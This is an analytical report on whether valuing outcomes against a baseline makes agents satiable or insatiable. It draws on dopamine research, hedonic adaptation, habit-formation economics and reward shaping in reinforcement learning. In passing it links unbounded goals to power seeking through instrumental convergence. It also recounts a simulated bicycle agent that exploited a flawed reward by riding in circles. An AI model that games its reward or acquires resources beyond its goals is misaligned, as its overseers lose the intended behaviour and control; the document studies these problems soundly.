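# Whether valuing things relative to a baseline makes an agent satiable or insatiable

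## The two readings and the terms they use

Neuroscience, economics and psychology share the idea that people and animals often judge an outcome by comparison. A salary of 44,000 euros pleases someone who earned 40,000 last year but disappoints someone who earned 50,000. An agent's baseline, or reference point, is the level it compares an outcome with, and it judges the outcome by the gap between the two. An agent is anything that chooses between outcomes, such as a person, a rat or a program that has learned to play chess. Its baseline may be a bodily set point such as a temperature of 37 degrees, an expectation, or what it had yesterday.

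An agent is satiable if some attainable amount is enough for it, so that more is worth nothing or almost nothing to it. It is insatiable if no amount, once reached, removes its reason to seek more. Valuing things relative to a baseline seems at first to make an agent insatiable, because the baseline can rise with every gain. It can also seem to make an agent satiable, because wants centred on a baseline look like ones the agent can meet.

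Suppose an employee gets a 10% raise. She is delighted, but a year later the extra money no longer pleases her. She might then seek another raise, since only that could bring the pleasure back. Or she might have settled into a comfortable income and think about it as little as someone who has just eaten thinks about food.

The satisfaction from a raise does fade, although probably over more than a year. In *Wage increases do not have a persistent effect on job satisfaction* (University of Basel, 2018), the economists Patric Diriwaechter and Elena Shvartsman report on almost 33,500 observations from a representative German survey. Job satisfaction rose after a wage increase, and rose more when the increase was larger than that of the employee's peers. The effect had almost disappeared within four years. Reactions to wage cuts were also temporary. But they measured job satisfaction, which doesn't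 show whether an employee whose satisfaction has fallen back is looking for more money.

### The insatiable reading

The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz gives the clearest modern case for insatiability. He bases it on the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. In *Dopamine reward prediction error coding* (2016), he argued that prediction errors make us strive for more rewards, and he considered this a beneficial trait in evolution.

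Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, described a loop. When an agent receives a better reward than it predicted, the positive prediction error raises its next prediction. The same reward then produces a smaller error or none, so an agent that is drawn to positive errors has to find something better, which raises the prediction again. The agent stops only when it can find nothing better, not when it has had enough, and it resumes searching if a better reward comes within reach. Schultz thought the loop might explain why the happiness from a higher income fades until more income is needed to sustain it, and he counted restlessness, greed and overconsumption among its harmful effects. In a remark published by the British Neuroscience Association, he called it the process that makes us want a bigger car or house, or a promotion.

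Psychologists had described something similar decades earlier. The phrase "hedonic treadmill" comes from Brickman and Campbell (1971), *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, and now names the tendency of happiness to return towards its earlier level after gains and losses. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, trace the idea to Harry Helson's work on perception in the 1940s. Helson proposed that a medium weight feels heavy to someone who has mostly lifted light objects, and light to someone who has been lifting heavy ones. Brickman and Campbell applied this idea to pleasure. They called pleasure as a goal "an ever-receding illusion", because each good thing raises the level that feels neutral, so the satisfaction wears off and only a constant stream of new good things could make it last.

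The wearing-off of pleasure explains why people on the hedonic treadmill stay in place, but not why they keep running. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) gives the original theory's explanation, which is that people keep striving because they wrongly believe greater happiness lies just around the corner, in the next goal or relationship, and do not notice that the effort is futile in the long run. Schultz's loop requires no mistaken belief, because positive errors strengthen whatever behaviour produced them. On Brickman and Campbell's theory, a person who saw through the illusion might therefore stop striving, but it is much less clear that understanding Schultz's loop would free anyone from it.

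### The satiable reading

Hunger is the model case for the opposite view. An animal gets hungry, looks for food, eats, and stops looking. Most of the quantities that a body regulates work in roughly this way because they have a healthy range. Too much heat or glucose is harmful, and so is too little. An agent made up of such feedback loops wants enough of each thing and does not behave as if it were maximising some fixed quantity without limit. On this reading, the hedonic treadmill is another such loop, in which a good event lifts the mood and the mood then returns to normal.

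The reading matters to AI safety because of the worry that agents with open-ended goals will seek power. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so an agent that always has a use for more of something also has a standing reason to acquire them. This is usually called instrumental convergence. That reason is far weaker if the agent's goal has a ceiling it can easily get close to. On this reading, finding a baseline in a machine would be reassuring.

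So the fading of pleasure counts as a cause of restlessness in one argument and as a sign of moderation in the other. Writing down the baseline helps show how this can happen.

### How a baseline moves

Let x be the outcome an agent gets in some period, say this year's salary, and let r be its baseline. The agent judges the gap, x − r. A fixed baseline, also called a set point, does not move with what the agent obtains. A moving baseline drifts towards what the agent has been getting, and the simplest rule for the drift is

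new r = old r + α(x − r)

where α, the adaptation rate, is the share of the gap that closes in each period. With α at 0 the baseline never moves. With α at 1 it jumps straight to the latest outcome, so that the agent compares today with yesterday and with nothing else. In between, r is a weighted average of everything the agent has had, in which recent outcomes weigh most. Learning theorists use the same rule for predictions. There r is the predicted reward, and x − r is the prediction error.

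Suppose α is one half per year and the employee has earned 40,000 euros for years, so that r is 40,000. Her pay then rises to 44,000. The gap is 4,000 at first, then 2,000 after one year, 1,000 after two, 500 after three and 250 after four. By then about 6% of the original gap is left, which would fit the German finding fairly well.

She has adapted, meaning that x stayed where it was and r caught up with it. She would be satiated if a further increase in x were worth nothing to her, but nothing in the rule implies that. If she gets another 4,000 euros in the fourth year, the gap grows to 4,250, slightly more than after the first rise. If the gap is what she values, she has almost completely stopped enjoying the first rise but has just as much to gain from a second. A person can also be satiated without having adapted. Someone may still love her house after ten years in it and have no wish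 for a larger one.

Under this rule, only the agent's own outcomes change r. But Brickman and Campbell, as Luhmann and Intelisano explain, thought that people also compare themselves with others around them, and that this comparison is especially powerful. A salary can be higher than ever and still disappoint if colleagues earn more. The rule also leaves out the effect of expectations. The German employees were already more satisfied a year before the rise took effect.

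In this report, "baseline" always means a level of outcomes, such as a salary. Research on happiness usually uses "baseline" and "set point" to mean the level of happiness to which people return. On the hedonic treadmill, happiness can return to the same level because the baseline for outcomes has moved.

### Reward, discounting and expected value

In most of this literature, reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent at one moment. It is subjective in that it depends on what the outcome does for that agent, so a litre of water is a larger reward in a desert than beside a lake.

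An agent that looks ahead has to weigh rewards that come at different times. The standard method is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor below 1 for each period the agent has to wait for it. With a factor of 0.9 a year, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes next year and 8.1 if it comes the year after. At that rate, a reward of 1 every year forever, starting now, has a total value of 10. Without discounting, the total would grow without limit, even though no single year brings more than 1.

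The expected value of a gamble is its average result over many tries, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 million has an expected value of 10,000.

### What the dispute runs together

An argument about whether baselines make agents insatiable may actually be about one of four separate questions: whether the agent's valuation has a ceiling, whether the baseline moves, whether "insatiable" describes the agent's feelings or its choices, or whether it applies to one good or to everything the agent wants. Answering one of these questions settles little about the others.

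A bounded valuation has a ceiling that no outcome can exceed. For example, an agent might value a gain of g = x − r at g/(1 + g). A gain of 9 is then worth 0.9, a gain of 99 is worth 0.99, and no gain is worth as much as 1. This agent prefers a certain gain of 99 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 million, because the gamble is worth less than 0.001 to it. An agent that values each unit equally would take the gamble, which has an expected value of 10,000. A bounded agent is moderate in the sense that it values no extreme outcome much more than a good one, so it has little reason to take long shots. It still prefers a larger gain to a smaller one, but the difference in value soon becomes negligible.

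A ceiling is compatible with a baseline of either sort, and so is the absence of one.

| | The baseline stays put | The baseline follows outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The valuation has a ceiling | Body temperature, where nothing is better than being on target | An employee who rates each year's pay from 0 to 10 by comparing it with last year's |
| The valuation has no ceiling | A salesperson who values every euro of commission equally and earns it on each sale above a constant quota | A learner whose reward is the outcome minus the prediction, however large the difference |

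The salesperson has a fixed baseline and no reason ever to stop selling. Body temperature is a satiable want because going past the target is no improvement, and a baseline can be fixed without having that property. A ceiling on value also doesn't guarantee contentment if the baseline moves. For the agent that values a gain at g/(1 + g), one more unit on top of a gap of 99 is worth about 0.0001. Once the baseline has caught up and the gap is back to zero, one more unit is worth 0.5, so the agent has much more reason to seek it even though the ceiling hasn't changed.

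Schultz's account centres on the movement of the baseline. In a system with a set point, he wrote, an error changes the behaviour and returns the system to where it was, while in reward learning the error changes the prediction itself, which can rise without preset bounds. His account does not require valuation to be unbounded. The monkeys whose choices he described often valued juice along an S-shaped curve that flattened out at larger amounts. Fading pleasure alone may not show that a baseline has moved. Luhmann and Intelisano compared Helson's theory with a rival one by Richard Solomon and John Corbit, in which a pleasant event sets off an automatic counter-reaction. In the rival theory, pleasure also weakens, but the neutral level stays where it was.

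Claims about feeling and claims about choice call for different evidence. The German survey recorded how people felt, while Schultz relied heavily on experiments that record choices, in which rodents and monkeys repeat whatever action leads to stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Feeling and choice can diverge sharply. Scientific American's *Dopamine* describes an experiment in which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues used electrodes to raise dopamine levels in rats. The rats ate far more voraciously than usual but gave no sign of enjoying the food more. Someone who says that people are never satisfied may mean that they feel flat or that they keep buying things, and evidence that they feel flat only weakly supports the claim that they keep buying. Even in Schultz's account, a choice does not have to involve surprise. He remarked that he would always go for a good piece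 of chocolate, better than predicted or not, because he likes it.

Finally, hunger is only one want, and an agent that satisfies it may still have others. A person who has had enough dinner may spend the evening working towards a promotion, and after the promotion want a seat on the board. Each want could be satiable, but she would never run out of things to pursue as long as new wants kept arriving. On the treadmill that Diener and colleagues describe, people likewise move on to the next goal instead of accumulating more of the last one. Schultz's claim, in its more developed form, also concerns the whole sequence of rewards, since the learner maximises their discounted sum and may accept a smaller reward along the way. The satiable reading is plausible mainly because some single needs have a natural stopping point. It would apply to a whole agent only if the agent's needs were few enough,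 or stable enough, for it to meet them all.

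## An agent paid for improvement: a worked example

Suppose a shop pays its manager a yearly bonus equal to the rise in profit over the previous year, and deducts any fall from her pay. In thousands of euros, profit is 100 when she arrives and 120, 110 and 150 over the next three years. Her bonuses are 20, −10 and 40, which add up to 50, the profit in her last year minus the profit when she arrived. This example and the calculations based on it below are this report's own.

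The total had to come out that way. Written in full, the bonuses are

(120 − 100) + (110 − 120) + (150 − 110) = 150 − 100

and every figure except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The shop pays her only for change, and her baseline jumps each year to the latest result. Yet to earn the largest total bonus she should simply aim for the highest possible profit in her final year, just as if her contract paid her once, at the end, for the level.

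Pay for improvement differs slightly from a share of every year's profit. Her contract pays the same total whether profit reaches 150 at once and stays there or reaches it only in the last year. A manager paid a share of each year's profit would much prefer the early rise. Discounting will remove this difference, at least for an agent with no final year.

Some developers already train AI agents on rewards of this type. *Tev* (2026) describes a reward for progress on long tasks, where the reward for each step is the change in a score. The score equals 1 if and only if the finished work passes its check. Over a whole attempt, the rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one, so an agent gains nothing by undoing progress and making it again.

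The cancellation works only if declines count too. If the shop never took money back, the manager could let profit swing between 100 and 150 and collect 50 every other year. Something like this happened to Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm in 1998, when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. According to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) quantifies the same fault in a small grid world, where an agent that collects only the positive part of each change can earn up to about 2.0 in discounted reward by shuttling between two neighbouring squares.

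Such an agent is insatiable, but it wants to repeat the same gain over and over, not to reach a higher level. This happens because it isn't penalized for losses. A moving baseline that counts losses in full doesn't have this effect.

### A lagging baseline and a discounted future

Most baselines lag behind the agent's current level. In this example, the agent's baseline r closes a share α of the gap to its current level x each period, and the agent multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ for every period of delay. Its reward in each period is the gap x − r. For now, its valuation is linear, meaning that it values every unit of gap equally, including losses.

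Let X be the discounted sum of all its outcomes, from now on without end, and R the discounted sum of all its baselines. The agent's total reward is X − R. Each baseline after the first equals (1 − α) times the previous baseline plus α times the previous outcome, and it arrives one period later, so it carries one more factor of γ. If r₀ is the starting baseline, then

R = r₀ + γ(1 − α)R + γαX

Solving this for R and subtracting the result from X gives

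total reward = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γα) × X − r₀/(1 − γ + γα)

This holds as long as outcomes don't grow so fast that discounting fails to keep the sums finite.

The last term depends only on where the baseline starts, which the agent can't change. A higher starting baseline lowers the total reward from every plan by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how the plans rank. The remaining term is X, the discounted sum of levels, times a positive number. So although the moving baseline changes how much reward the agent gets, an agent that foresees how its baseline will move, and is rewarded only for exceeding it, ranks all its plans exactly as an agent rewarded for the level would.

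With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.01/0.109, or about 0.092. Suppose the agent receives one extra unit, once. This puts its outcome 1 above its baseline today, but it also raises the baseline, so ordinary outcomes score slightly lower for many periods afterwards. Those later losses have a discounted total of about 0.908, which leaves a net gain of about 0.092.

Computer scientists reached the same structure through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Designers often add small extra rewards to guide the learner towards a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. The circling bicycle shows its danger. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to add rewards without changing the best behaviour. Each state is given a number, its potential Φ, and the extra reward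 for each move is γ times the potential of the state the learner enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Any function of the state can serve as the potential. Without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

The moving baseline turns out to be a case of this. The gap can be split exactly into two parts:

x − r = kx + γΦ(new r) − Φ(old r)

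where k is the multiplier (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γα) and Φ(r) is r/(1 − γ + γα). With r at 0 and x at 1, the scaled level kx supplies 0.092 of the gap and the change in potential supplies 0.908, the same two figures as before. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not alter which behaviour is best, and by Ng and colleagues' theorem adding the potential term does not either. Eric Wiewiora's work gives another way to see how little the potential matters. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner receiving such rewards updates exactly like one that receives none but starts with different estimates of how good its options are.

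Individual steps around a loop can still carry positive rewards under the theorem, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. But the discounted sum is the same for every policy, so going round again can't raise it. That result assumes a bounded potential and an infinite horizon. The same kind of cancellation occurs when an agent is rewarded for reducing its hunger or for beating its own predictions, though *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) has to assume that the predictions stay frozen or change slowly.

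The equivalence breaks down when there is a last period. If episodes end, the potential of every final state must be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, citing work by Marek Grześ. An agent with a moving baseline does not meet that condition unless it receives a final penalty for the height its baseline has reached. Suppose it lives for ten periods and can have one extra unit in either the first or the last. An agent rewarded for levels takes the unit in the first period, when it is worth 1, because it would be worth only 0.91 in the last. An agent rewarded for gaps waits until the last period. For this agent, the early unit is worth only 0.41 because it raises the baseline and so lowers the rewards in the next nine periods, while the late unit is worth the full 0.91 because no periods follow it. So the claim that both agents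 want the same thing holds strictly only for very long lives, or for agents that do not plan around their own end.

### Foresighted and naive agents

So far the agent has taken into account that its baseline will move. Such an agent is foresighted, while a naive agent plans as though its baseline will stay fixed. Economists make the same distinction between "rational" and "myopic" habits.

Suppose an agent gets a permanent gain of 1, such as a lasting pay rise. The naive agent expects the gap to stay at 1 forever, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. The foresighted agent knows that the gap will shrink to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, and values the same gain at 1/0.109, or about 9.2. This difference doesn't affect their choices if they care only about outcomes, because both then want the largest X, but it matters as soon as gains take effort.

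Suppose the gain requires a single effort with a disutility of 30. The foresighted agent declines, since 9.2 is less than 30. The naive agent accepts, expecting to come out 70 ahead, and ends up about 21 behind. Once its baseline has caught up, another unit offered for the same effort looks worth 100 again, and the naive agent accepts again. It can repeat this for as long as the offers continue, making itself worse off each time. People on Brickman and Campbell's treadmill also keep running because of a mistaken belief about the next gain. Here, the naive agent overestimates the value of each unit by 90.8.

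An agent with no moving baseline, rewarded for the level in every period, would also value the gain at 100 and accept, and it would be right to. The naive agent works exactly as hard, which is excessive only because its benefit does not last. With a linear valuation, then, a moving baseline never makes an agent strive more than valuing the level itself would, and it makes foresighted agents strive less. The difference grows with patience. If γ rises to 0.999, the naive agent values the permanent unit at 1,000 and the foresighted one at 9.9. However patient the foresighted agent becomes, it will never value the unit above 1/α, which is 10.

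Real people are probably somewhere between foresighted and naive. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) argued that people know the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. In their model, a person's forecast of a future pleasure is a weighted average of its true value and its value under today's tastes. She is foresighted if the weight on today's tastes is 0 and naive if it is 1. In the example above, an agent with a weight of one half values the permanent unit at about 55. Even a weight of 0.23 is enough to make the agent take on the effort of 30 and regret it.

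Their evidence comes partly from adaptation. Patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted what their quality of life would be a year later, with a new kidney or without one. Those who got one had expected to be better off than they then reported, and those who did not had expected to be worse off. The pattern also appears with hunger, which people have had every chance to learn about. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, office workers chose a snack that they would receive a week later:

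| | Will be hungry next week | Will have just eaten next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% chose an unhealthy snack | 42% |
| Had just eaten when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers did allow for next week's hunger, since the numbers in both rows fall from left to right. But their hunger today also affected their choices, although it should have had no bearing on what they would want in a week. Loewenstein and colleagues consider the objection that patients and healthy people use rating scales differently, and cite a study in which making the scales more precise increased the discrepancy.

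They then applied the bias to spending. In their model, a person's enjoyment depends on her consumption minus a "habit stock" that follows past consumption by the same rule as the baseline here. They assumed that each further unit above the habit stock adds less enjoyment than the one before. If her best plan is to let her spending rise over her life, projection bias makes her plan to spend too much early on. She may also revise her plans as her habits grow. In a three-period version with the usual shapes of utility function, she spends more in the second period than she had planned. She also values an extra unit of income more as time passes, which suggests she might work longer hours or retire later than planned. An earlier version of *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* listed "excessive pursuit of a high material standard of living" among the behaviours the model helps to explain.

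Loewenstein and colleagues made the point about work cautiously, because it assumes that people do not judge leisure against a baseline. The example supports their caution. If the agent got used to effort as quickly as to income, it would lose only about 2.8 in the long run from a single effort of 30, because later rest would feel better by comparison. Even the foresighted agent would then accept the offer, as an agent paid for levels does. Loewenstein and colleagues also mention evidence that people predict their retirement dates fairly well, which counts somewhat against the idea that most people keep increasing how much they plan to work.

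### Putting a ceiling on value

Now let the valuation be bounded. The agent values a gap of g, for gaps of zero or more, at

1 − e^(−g/10)

A gap of 10 is worth 0.632, a gap of 50 is worth 0.993, and no gap is worth as much as 1.

If the baseline stays fixed at 0, the agent is satiable in the sense that matters for behaviour. Once it has 50 units per period, any number of further units could add at most 0.007 to the value of any period. The fifty-first unit adds 0.0006, compared with 0.095 for the first.

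With a moving baseline (α = 0.1 again), the same agent has to keep climbing to stay equally satisfied. Suppose it reaches a gap of 10, worth 0.632. The baseline closes a tenth of the gap each period, so it rises by 1, and the agent needs 1 more unit every period to keep the gap at 10, or 1,000 more after 1,000 periods. In general, holding a gap of g takes αg more units each period. If the agent stays where it is, the value of its position falls to 0.294 after ten periods and to about 0.005 after fifty. The discounted total value is 63.2 if it keeps climbing and about 7.1 if it doesn't. The number of units it needs therefore grows without limit, even though the value it can get in any one period is capped.

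The table shows how much a foresighted agent values getting one more unit in every period from now on. It gives this value first for when the agent has nothing, then for when it has had 50 units per period long enough for any moving baseline to catch up. The linear and bounded rows use different scales of value, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Valuation | Baseline | Worth of a permanent unit, starting from 0 | The same, after a long time at 50 |
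|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fixed at 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear | Moving | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Bounded | Fixed at 0 | 9.5 | 0.06 |
| Bounded | Moving | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Already having 50 makes a difference only for the bounded agent with a fixed baseline. The moving baseline lowers the worth of a unit to an agent that starts with nothing, but raises it from 0.06 to 0.89, about fourteenfold, for a bounded agent that has long had plenty. This last comparison is the only one in the table that supports the insatiable reading, and it requires both the ceiling and the moving baseline.

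Even in this case, a bounded agent with foresight increases what it takes gradually, though it never has enough. Suppose the world can supply at most 100 units per period. A naive bounded agent takes all 100 immediately, expecting a discounted total of nearly 100, but gets about 24 as its baseline catches up. It would get about 40 if it started at 10 and added one unit per period until it reached the limit. Both plans have the same undiscounted total gap of 1,000, because the gaps sum to the total change in the baseline divided by α. But under a bounded valuation, a gap of 100 is worth much less than ten gaps of 10, so the agent does better by spreading the gaps out.

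### The same pattern in models of habit

Economists have worked with rising baselines for decades under the name of habit formation. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) uses the same baseline rule as this example and credits this version of it to Luc Wathieu. *Does More Money Buy You More Happiness?* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) adds comparison with other people, so the reference level depends partly on what a person is used to and partly on what her peers have. Gains are valued at the square root of their distance above the reference level, so their value grows more and more slowly but has no ceiling. Losses weigh 2.25 times as much. If a person's budget is too small for what she or her peers are used to, her best plan can be to stop consuming for some periods so that her reference level falls, and then increase consumption again.

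They illustrate the treadmill with two young professionals in Japan. Mr Yoshi lives in the 1950s on 10 units of income. Ms Yuki lives in the 1990s on 50, and wants a house, a car and holidays abroad. If income has risen by one unit a year and the reference level has followed one unit behind, the two are equally happy. This is the same climb as in the bounded example, with an adaptation rate of 1 and a gap of 1.

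Their calculations also show how far poor foresight moves spending from the best plan. A person has 100 units to spend over ten periods. Her habits adjust completely from one period to the next, but a fifth of her reference level depends on peers who always have 10. The best plan starts at 2.5 units and rises every period to 23.1 in the last. The final jump looks like the end effect described above, since no later period will be compared with the last one. Someone who foresees only half the change in her reference level starts at 5.8 and ends at 11.4. In the second period she already spends 8.5 instead of the 8.1 she had planned.

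| Plan | Total utility |
|---|---|
| Best possible plan | 11.7 |
| What the half-foresighted person expects in the first period | 21.1 |
| What she gets | 8.4 |

Baucells and Sarin suggest that the gap between hope and result may push her to work harder for more income, a chase they call futile. But in their model, a larger budget would still make a person happier if she planned the rise properly, though each increase would add less than the last. They chose their parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so the size of the loss should not be taken literally.

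Baucells and Sarin also found that poor foresight distorts which goods people pursue. In their example, one good is subject to habit and the other has a fixed reference level of 4 units per period. They count sleep, shelter and friendship among the goods that people hardly get used to. Out of a budget of 100, the best plan gives 68 units to the good with the fixed baseline. The half-foresighted person gives it only 47, because she keeps spending on the other good to stay ahead of her habits. Her total utility is 8.2 instead of the possible 12. They quote Adam Smith's similar observation that the narrow capacity of the stomach limits the desire for food, while the desire for the conveniences and ornaments of buildings, dress and furniture seems to have no limit.

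Getting used to something can also make a person more attached to it without making her want more of it. In Baucells and Sarin's model of habit alone, a newcomer would give up 1 unit of utility for a portion of a good. Once one portion per period has become fully normal, she would give up 2.25 for the same portion, because going without it has become a loss. They model satiation separately, as a fullness that builds up with recent consumption and wears off with time. If a person consumes one portion every period, her willingness to pay for it falls under satiation alone. When habit and satiation are combined, it falls at first and then rises as the effect of habit becomes stronger than that of satiation. For example, someone new to opera tires of it quickly, while a habitual listener can listen to music all day and pay more for the next ticket.

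## Hunger and dopamine: a fixed and a moving baseline in one animal

An animal looking for food has both a fixed and a moving baseline. Its body needs a roughly constant amount of energy, whatever the animal has been eating. Its brain also predicts how much food each action will bring, and adjusts those predictions to what the animal has been getting. Hunger is the model case for the satiable reading, while the insatiable reading relies on how the brain responds to prediction errors. Neither case describes the whole animal, because it has both baselines.

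### The reward from a meal

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals choose actions that reduce their drive, which measures how far their needs are from their set points. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned the idea into a formula:

drive = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each h is the current level of something the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, and h* is its set point. The constants n and m determine how much large deviations count compared with small ones. The reward from eating something is the drive before eating it minus the drive after.

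Keramati and Gutkin set n above m and both above 1. If n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the deviation. Suppose an animal is 10 units short of energy, so its drive is 100, and each portion of food supplies 2 units.

| Portion | Energy afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 short | 64 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 short | 36 | 28 |
| 3 | 4 short | 16 | 20 |
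| 4 | 2 short | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | At the set point | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 over | 4 | −4 |
| 7 | 4 over | 16 | −12 |

The sixth portion has a negative reward because the drive depends only on the distance from the set point, so an animal with 2 units too many is as badly off as one with 2 too few. The first five rewards add up to 100, the animal's starting drive, and no meal can give it a larger total.

The reward here is a change, like the shop manager's bonus. But profit can rise without limit, whereas the drive can't fall below zero. The animal's set point makes it satiable, even though it is rewarded for change.

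The same formula makes the animal cautious. It values one certain portion at 36 and an even chance of two portions or none at 32. Keramati and Gutkin also simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point without knowing which actions were good. It stayed within 40 units of the set point for a million trials. One need can also reduce the value of meeting another. If the animal is also 10 units short of water, the first portion of food is worth about 23 instead of 36, which fits experiments in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

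In the original model, an agent that has reached its set point never needs to act again. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) points out that real bodies use up what they take in, and introduces a version in which the internal state drifts even if the agent does nothing, so the agent has to keep regulating itself for as long as it lives. The agent is still satiable, because it needs only enough to replace what it has used.

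A more serious difficulty is that an animal has to judge food before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that taste and smell supply an estimate of how much the food will reduce the drive. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight into the stomach in the other. The first group began using the yellow key and stopped once they had drunk enough. The second group never did, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. But when experimenters split the water between the two routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount, regardless of the proportions.

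Tasting the water made the animals work for it, and absorbing it made them stop. An animal can overestimate how nourishing a food is from its taste, which is how Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin and some overeating. A fixed baseline keeps an animal moderate only if the animal can tell roughly how close it is to it.

### What dopamine neurons respond to

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain connect to brain areas involved in motivation and goal-directed behaviour. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared,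 and the neurons fired at the light but no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

Schultz and colleagues explained all three responses with an error formula from reinforcement learning:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward at this moment and V is the predicted discounted sum of rewards still to come. This is the same prediction error as before, except that changes in predicted future reward now count too. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the delay is short enough to ignore discounting. The light surprises a trained monkey and raises V from 0 to 1, so the error is 1. When the juice arrives, r is 1 and V falls back to 0, so the error is 0. If no juice arrives, r is 0 and V still falls, so the error is −1.

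Animals learn from reward prediction errors. If a light always precedes food, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If a sound then accompanies the light and the same food follows, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because it already expected the food. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* describes these errors as teaching signals.

Later work has complicated this picture. In *Dopamine reward prediction-error signalling*, Schultz (2016) describes the burst as a brief response to almost any noticeable event, followed by the main response, which reflects the reward's value. Individual neurons also vary. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports recordings from 44 reward-responsive neurons in rats. The group as a whole showed the usual pattern, but only 13 neurons changed their firing significantly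 when an unexpected reward arrived, and only 7 when an expected one failed to arrive.

A finding in mice is harder to reconcile with prediction-error theory. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* reports that dopamine rose when thirsty mice received a reward they should have fully predicted. This doesn't overturn the theory, because dopamine also fell when an expected reward was missing, as the theory predicts, and the mice had to start licking to get the reward. But if dopamine can rise for a fully predicted reward, a thirsty animal doesn't need a better reward than last time to get a dopamine response.

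### From prediction errors to always wanting more

The recordings show that the baseline moves. To conclude that an animal always wants more, Schultz also needs the premise that animals are attracted to positive errors themselves. His main evidence is self-stimulation. Rats will repeatedly press a lever to send an electric current into certain parts of their own brains, and many of the sites where this works contain dopamine cells or their connections. In more recent experiments that use light to activate dopamine neurons specifically, monkeys and rodents repeat actions that turn on the light. Rodents also learn to avoid actions that lead to inhibition of these neurons.

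That attraction keeps an animal seeking ever larger rewards in Schultz's loop. If it gets a worse reward than predicted, the prediction drops, so a modest reward can produce a dopamine burst again and the cycle can restart. Schultz thinks war or economic decline might inadvertently reset people's runaway expectations in the same way. But he notes that nobody has tested whether humans will work to stimulate their own dopamine neurons.

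The weak point in this argument is that an animal can learn from prediction errors without seeking them. Suppose a monkey can press one lever for 10 drops of juice or another for 4, and has used both so often that it predicts the amounts exactly. If it wanted surprise at the juice, it would have no reason to prefer the first lever, because neither amount surprises it any more. If it had only used past errors to learn what each lever brings, it would press the first lever every time and could go on doing so indefinitely.

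Schultz considers the related problem that bursts might draw animals away from a large, safe reward towards a small, uncertain one. He replies that this may happen for a while, but the animal will return to the large reward because its prediction for the small one is unlikely to exceed its prediction for the large one. This is probably right, but it means that an animal can keep choosing a reward it fully predicts because the reward is large, even if each reward is no better than the last.

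Self-stimulation experiments are also consistent with both an animal that wants prediction errors and an animal whose learning the experimenters have corrupted. When the reward is juice, the dopamine burst shrinks as the animal learns to predict it. An electrode makes the neurons fire however well the animal predicts the stimulation, so every lever press strengthens the behaviour as though it had gone better than expected. If each press produces an error of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the value the animal attaches to the lever rises to 1 after ten presses and to 10 after a hundred. The animal would press harder and harder even if it didn't want the burst itself.

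A reward can also be better than predicted without being better than the one before. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* treats the two as equivalent because predictions come from past rewards. That holds if rewards are regular, but if a lever delivers one drop of juice half the time, at random, the prediction settles at about half a drop. Every drop that comes is about half a drop better than predicted, although it is no larger than the last. Schultz himself notes that a fully predicted amount of juice still produces a burst if it comes at an unexpected moment. An animal that wanted bursts could get them from an irregular feeder for the rest of its life. If it ignored the disappointments in between, it would behave like a gambler, but it wouldn't need ever larger drops.

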